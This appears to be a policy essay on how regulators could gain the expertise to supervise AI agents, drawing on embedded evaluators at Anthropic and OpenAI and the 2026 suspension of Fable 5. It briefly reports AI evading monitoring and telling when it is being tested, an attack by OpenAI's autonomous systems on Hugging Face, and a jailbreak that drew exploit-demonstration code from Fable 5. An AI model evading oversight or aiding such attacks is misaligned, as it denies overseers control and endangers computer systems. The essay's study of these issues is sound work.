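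The regulator would also have to combine and interpret information from firms and suppliers. Reed and colleagues doubted that regulators had enough expertise to do this, and thought that perhaps only staff at the major AI companies did. They suggested that regulation might require those companies to do the analysis. This is their least convincing proposal, because it resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing, whose employees had the expertise but also had an interest in meeting the company's schedule. It would also give companies like Microsoft considerable influence over how regulators understand the risk, although the other proposals would subject those companies to more regulation than they face now.

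It is also hard to decide when an agent has performed badly enough to break a rule. Where the rules require only reasonable care, Reed and colleagues proposed that an agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Experienced bankers could then judge its decisions much as doctors judge other doctors. They could easily judge the savings example, because no competent adviser would lock up money that a customer needed in three weeks. The standard is harder to apply to an agent that beats human advisers on average but occasionally makes a mistake that none of them would make.

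Finally, they wanted reviewers to oversee an agent while it is running, with immediate access to its logs and test results and possibly the power to suspend it. Since an agent can act faster than people can read its logs, other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring.

### Making firms pay for every loss

A simpler solution would be to hold firms strictly responsible for what their agents do, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A bank that had to pay for every loss its agents caused would have a strong reason to test them, limit them, or decide not to use them. The FCA would not need to understand the software. If this worked, it would refute the first premise of Allen's argument, that an agency can control an activity only if it can set standards and check that they are met.

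Some regulators already come close to this position. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated system wrongly flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defense because an organization that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results.

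Strict responsibility probably works well when a large bank makes small mistakes that customers notice. But it may be less strict than it sounds. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators publish guidance and usually treat firms that followed it more leniently, so the test in practice becomes whether the firm was diligent. Officials need expertise to judge this, because they have to know what a careful firm would have done.

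Like a large fine, strict responsibility does little to deter a firm that couldn't pay. Suppose a start-up with £2 million runs an agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing £500 million in losses. The expected loss to the public is £5 million a year, but the start-up has only £2 million to lose, so its expected loss is £20,000. If removing the danger cost £100,000, doing so would make the public much better off, but the start-up would save money by leaving it in place. Parliament could require insurance, and some insurers have begun to offer cover for AI. But to set a price, an insurer would have to work out how likely the agent was to fail, and it may know no more about that than the FCA does.

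Harm can also go unnoticed when it is spread across many firms. Suppose 40 banks use agents built on the same model, and each normally receives about three complaints a month about savings transfers. After an update, each receives about five. A bank that averages three complaints will get five or more in nearly one month out of five by chance, so most banks would see no reason to investigate. Across all 40, complaints would rise from about 120 to 200, which would almost never happen by chance. Each bank could compensate every customer who complained without anyone discovering that the banks shared a problem. Mills made a similar argument for monitoring across firms, since each may see only a small change.

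Sometimes no single firm causes the harm. If thousands of agents read the same news and move their customers' savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon, they could cause a bank run, even though each may be acting sensibly for its own customer. Human depositors have often panicked together without planning to, so Reed and colleagues went too far when they contrasted agents with people, whose correlated behavior they called "always intentional". But agents could cause a run faster, and it is hard to see which firm should pay for the damage.

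### What expertise would have to mean

Allen preferred testing software to reading its code, and testing is still possible with an AI agent. But the explanations she wanted from programmers are much less useful, because they may not know why the agent acted as it did. An agency also can't fully verify that software does what the firm says if the firm can't say what the software will do in an unfamiliar situation. A regulator therefore needs a different kind of expertise from what British inspectors looked for at Sizewell B.

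A regulator needs to know, among other things, how to test an AI system's behavior. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told the Treasury Committee that the agency was about to start testing AI systems with firms. One firm wanted to give its chatbot a conversational voice, and would have to ensure that it didn't give personal advice. An official can check this without understanding the model, but has to know the tricks people use to get around such restrictions. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Reed and colleagues warned that training may lead some agents to find ways around monitoring that gets in the way of their goals.

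Limits on what an agent can do are more dependable. In the savings example, the bank merely told the agent to use instant-access accounts. It could also have used an ordinary program to block transfers to any account that wasn't on an approved list. The customer would then have kept her deposit, even though nobody understood the agent's mistake. Such a block resembles the simple backup circuits at Sizewell B, and the FCA could reasonably expect a senior manager to put one in place. A lawyer can write that requirement, but an engineer has to confirm that the agent can't get around the block.

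An agent can still do a lot of harm within its limits. If a fault made it choose accounts that pay half a percentage point less than the best available, a customer with £40,000 would lose £200 a year and probably never notice. A million such customers would lose £200 million a year. To detect this, the FCA would need to collect data from many firms and compare the agents' choices with the alternatives, which is mostly a job for statisticians.

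Mills proposes using AI supervision to find such patterns. The FCA's own agents could prepare an action, but a person would have to approve it. This would keep officials in charge of enforcement but make the FCA slower than the agents it supervises. Firms would therefore need automatic stops for emergencies, like the trading halts in stock markets. If the FCA built its monitoring on the same models that firms use, it might miss the same problems they do.

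Whether an agency can acquire this expertise depends on how much it needs. Mutton thought it unrealistic to train every supervisor to interrogate an AI model, and wanted enough specialists to question a firm's most important choices, a goal that seems achievable. Nobody, including the company that built it, can yet predict what a general AI model will do in every situation. If Allen's "until" required that ability, no agency could meet the condition today, however many engineers it hired.

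A less skilled regulator could still allow a savings agent with tight limits and keep most of its control, because it would know the worst the agent could do even if it couldn't predict the agent's next action. It could not know the worst that an agent with broad authority to borrow, invest and switch providers for millions of people might do. In that case Allen's claim holds, and some of the authority the regulator gives up passes to nobody.

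## Where an agency can get the expertise

Allen's claim applies only until government can supervise software. An agency might acquire that ability by hiring engineers, sharing them with other agencies, borrowing them from outside government, or having software do some of the checking.

| Source | What it can check | Cost | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Applications, tests and later changes in the agency's own field | Salaries every year, in competition with technology companies | Budget cuts or better offers can remove them quickly | The FAA test pilots who knew that Boeing had enlarged MCAS |
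| Shared expert body | Questions common to many agencies, such as how to test an AI model | One budget for many users | Limited knowledge of each industry, and often no right to demand access | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Borrowed experts | Whatever the contract or the firm lets them see | Fees, or nothing if the firm or a donor pays | Dependence on the contractor or the firm | Evaluators working inside Anthropic |
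| Supervisory software | Large volumes of records, for patterns somebody has thought to look for | Expensive to build, cheap for each check | Somebody has to check the software | The SEC's search for manipulated earnings |

### Hiring and keeping engineers

An agency's own engineers can question an application, demand better tests, and still be there when the firm changes its software. The agency may not need many. Ten engineers, at a full cost of $400,000 each, would come to $4 million a year, about 1 percent of the CFTC's recent annual budget of $365 million.

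Recruiting and keeping experts is the harder problem. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000. The CFTC and the SEC can pay somewhat more, but a senior engineer at a leading AI company can earn several times as much. Some people will accept lower pay for interesting public work, though probably not if they expect to lose the job within a year.

That fear became more reasonable in 2025, when the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce. The CFTC's full-time staff fell 21 percent, from 708 at the end of September 2024 to 556 a year later, according to its inspector general. Reuters reported that more than a quarter of the roughly 770 employees at NHTSA, the road-safety agency, were set to leave that year. NHTSA had already dismissed several people from its small office for automated driving.

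In February 2025, the FDA dismissed recent hires at its medical device center, including people who reviewed AI products, and within about a week asked many of them to come back. In March, the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs but promised to spare inspectors and drug and device reviewers.

These figures cover all kinds of staff, so they don't show how many software experts the agencies lost. But the early dismissals fell mainly on employees in their first year or two, who have less legal protection. If an agency has just begun to hire engineers, most of them will be in that group.

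Fees can make an agency less dependent on yearly budgets. Device makers pay the FDA fees that fund part of its reviewing, so the money grows with the industry. But Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA has negotiated terms with the companies, which gives the companies some influence over the agency's priorities. Money also can't prevent the kind of skill loss the FAA may have suffered when its engineers stopped doing certification work themselves.

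### A shared expert body

Few agencies receive enough applications involving software to keep a specialist team busy. If ten agencies each receive two a year, ten separate teams would be idle much of the time, while one shared team could handle all 20 and learn from each. Allen's "hub" is attractive for this reason. She wrote in The Regulatory Review that Congress might more realistically pay for a hub than raise every agency's budget.

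Her candidate for financial agencies was the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to collect and analyze data on risks to the financial system. It can subpoena data from financial companies, a power that most expert bodies lack. But the drastic cuts it later faced make it a poor choice for now. They also show that when agencies share a hub, a single budget decision can take the expertise away from all of them.

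Allen's more general candidate was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The office could judge software well. In 1988 it assessed a proposed national missile defense system and concluded that its software would have a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time the country needed it in a war. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand, which is also a problem with liquidation software and AI agents.

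Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it again. Attempts to do so have failed, and since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done similar work. But the Office of Technology Assessment wrote studies for legislators and did not inspect products for regulators, so a revived version would need a new role as well as a budget.

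For AI, the closest thing to a hub is a government testing body. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both employ people who can test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, and both have already tested commercial products. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the British institute and the US government had helped attack the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before the model's release in June.

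Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September, and that people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review such models. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a minister replied to a written parliamentary question in December that the institute still tests the world's most capable models before release and has strong relationships with the companies, including Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, because an institute that depends on good relationships with companies may get access to most models but not the one it most wants to test.

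These bodies also study general models, whereas a regulator usually has to judge a particular use. The institute might tell the FCA that a model tends to misread long documents, but the FCA would need someone who knows banking to see that this could freeze a house buyer's deposit. Utah had the same problem when technology specialists oversaw prescription renewals without a doctor among them. A hub can replace some of an agency's software engineers, but the agency still needs people who can explain what the software must not get wrong.

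### Borrowed experts

An agency can get expertise most quickly by hiring contractors, as the SEC found when it hired a trading firm to supply MIDAS. It can also rely on auditors whom the regulated firm pays. This costs the agency little, but an auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

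Britain's FCA has a better way to use private experts at a firm's expense. It can order a bank to commission a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technology consultant. The bank usually pays, but the FCA sets the questions, can reject the bank's choice of expert or appoint one itself, and receives the report. If the FCA had no AI engineers, it could still get a savings agent tested this way, though someone there would have to know which questions to ask.

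In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Previously, evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it, and the danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it stands to benefit from more of it, but an outsider with only a finished model plainly can't check who was monitoring the model during development.

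#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

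METR published its first assessment under these terms in November. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves AI could make models more dangerous faster than anyone can test them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. That is roughly half a person-year, compared with 250 for the Sizewell B software, though METR had a much narrower question. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its AI.

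The evaluators were willing to disagree with the company that hosted them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the company's report alone would not have known this was in doubt.

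However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

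A committee of the House of Commons asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused because the material could help rival developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for the report on those terms by 11 December.

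Byrne has the better argument because regulators routinely see trade secrets. A leak from a parliamentary committee is still a real risk. The exchange also shows how little of what an evaluator learns reaches government. METR could check the evidence itself, but Parliament has to trust the conclusions. Even if members received the full report, they would probably need the AI Security Institute's help to interpret it.

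#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research and Transluce each have a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Reviewing those tests may be more useful than Transluce running another test of its own.

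Critics thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

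The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could mean that the report appears after the company has replaced the model. Apollo and METR both obtained the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under.

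Both companies acted voluntarily. They had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The evaluators are probably as expert as anyone outside the companies, and the public knows more because of them. But a regulator cannot rely on them for supervision while the company it supervises chooses them, limits what they see, and can ask them to leave. A law could give similar teams a right of access and require them to report to the agency, much as the FCA's skilled persons do.

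### Software that supervises software

In a 2023 article on regulators' own technology, Allen argued for "suptech", or supervisory technology, which agencies use to oversee firms. The SEC already has some. In 2020 it announced its first two cases from a program that analyzes companies' accounts for signs that managers have adjusted earnings to meet forecasts. The software picked out suspicious patterns, and investigators then gathered the evidence. A mistake by this kind of software does little harm, because a person checks the result before anything happens to the company.

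*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI will do much of the work of complying with regulations, such as testing models, writing reports and disclosing incidents. It argues that this will work best if regulators automate some of their own work too. A company's AI could ask an agency's AI what a rule means and get an answer almost at once. The agency's AI could also read thousands of comments on a proposed rule.

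Automation would help agencies keep up with AI agents, which they cannot do by hiring more people. It could also let a small agency examine every transaction instead of a sample. The article accepts that some government tasks should remain with people, and that automating central ones carries its own risks.

One suggestion is to protect business secrets by having the agency's AI give guidance without any official reading the request, unless a dispute arises later. This could easily go wrong, because if the AI misinterpreted a rule, hundreds of companies could follow its advice before anyone at the agency noticed. The agency would have formal authority over guidance that none of its staff had seen. Officials would need to read at least a random sample of these exchanges, which they might be able to do without learning which company had asked.

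#### Who checks the checker

The article also proposes that some regulations take effect only when AI can cheaply check compliance with them. In its example, a law on models that help people make dangerous pathogens would take effect once the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to clear no more than 1 percent of the dangerous models, flag no more than 1 percent of the others, and cost at most $10,000 per model.

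Somebody would have to verify those error rates. By the formula used for Sizewell B, showing with 99 percent confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models takes

ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2

so the tool would have to identify 459 dangerous models in a row without a mistake. There may not be that many different ones in the world to test it on. Testers could make variants of a few models, but success on close copies would be weaker evidence.

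An agency would also need experts to sort out false alarms. If 10 models out of 10,000 are dangerous, a tool that just meets the standard will correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 100. The article's example requires the tool to produce a summary for human review, and the reviewers would have to pick out the 10 dangerous models from the roughly 110 flagged. So the tool reduces the number of models that experts must examine from 10,000 to about 110.

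An agency can test its own supervisory software by planting violations. If officials insert 200 known violations into a set of records and the software finds 190, it misses about 5 percent of violations like those. The test reveals little about violations nobody has imagined, and it doesn't show how the software copes with a firm that is trying to fool it, a danger the article acknowledges. As with reactor protection, a second checker helps most if it fails independently of the first. Eventually an official has to work out the right answer in some cases without the software, and an agency that has replaced its examiners will have nobody who can do this.

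### The power to stop and the ability to judge

An agency may have to act before it has any of this expertise. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models within days of their release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it turned both models off for everyone.

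The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considered the most likely basis to be a 2018 export law, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly.

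#### What is known of the technical basis

Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and the government had provided only verbal evidence.

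Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything in Amazon's report. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a coalition of cybersecurity experts made the same argument, which makes it more credible than if Anthropic alone had made it.

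Weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had asked of Fable 5, but someone using the same trick might have asked for something harder. Anthropic judged the trick too narrow for that and noted that no tester had found a general way around the safeguards. Officials who had only recently learned of the trick could reasonably have been less sure.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials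 had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

#### Who decided, and on what evidence

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

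The government therefore had people who could test the model, but it has not shown whether they did so before or after the order. If CAISI had already compared Fable 5 with weaker models, officials may have had a good reason that they kept secret. If it had not, they relied on Amazon's report to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models, so officials had reason to check the report carefully.

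The government did not need to understand the software to stop it, just as California did not when it suspended Cruise. The letter took effect at once, but it was a crude tool. Export law controls who may use a technology, while the problem was what the model would do for any user, American or foreign. The models went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality.

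Deciding when to use such a power is harder. In a hypothetical case, suspending a model for two weeks would cost its users and developer $300 million and prevent any attack the model would otherwise make possible in that time. If an attack would cost $30 billion, the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 1 percent. An official can sign the order without knowing whether the chance is 10 percent or one in 10,000. The order would prevent $3 billion in expected losses if the chance is 10 percent, but only $3 million, a hundredth of its cost, if the chance is one in 10,000.

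An official who can't tell these cases apart may stop too many products or too few. Companies will also find it hard to know what is expected of them. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, and pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. The criteria look sensible, but if the government simply adopts them, the companies it supervises will have written the standard for when it should stop their products.

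There are still good reasons to let an agency stop an activity before it is sure of the danger. Waiting for a full analysis could be disastrous if an attack is already under way, and a short suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack. The order would have been easier to defend if it had come with an expiry date, written reasons and a deadline for CAISI to report. Those conditions would have required an official who couldn't yet judge the danger to find an expert who could.

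The power to stop a system can also help an agency get expertise. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. By the time Anthropic got its models back, it had promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government tests, and technical staff to work beside the testers. CAISI might have needed years to pay for all this from its own budget. But the help comes from the company whose models CAISI has to judge, so the agency's own staff will need to know enough to notice if Anthropic's engineers are steering them toward the wrong tests.
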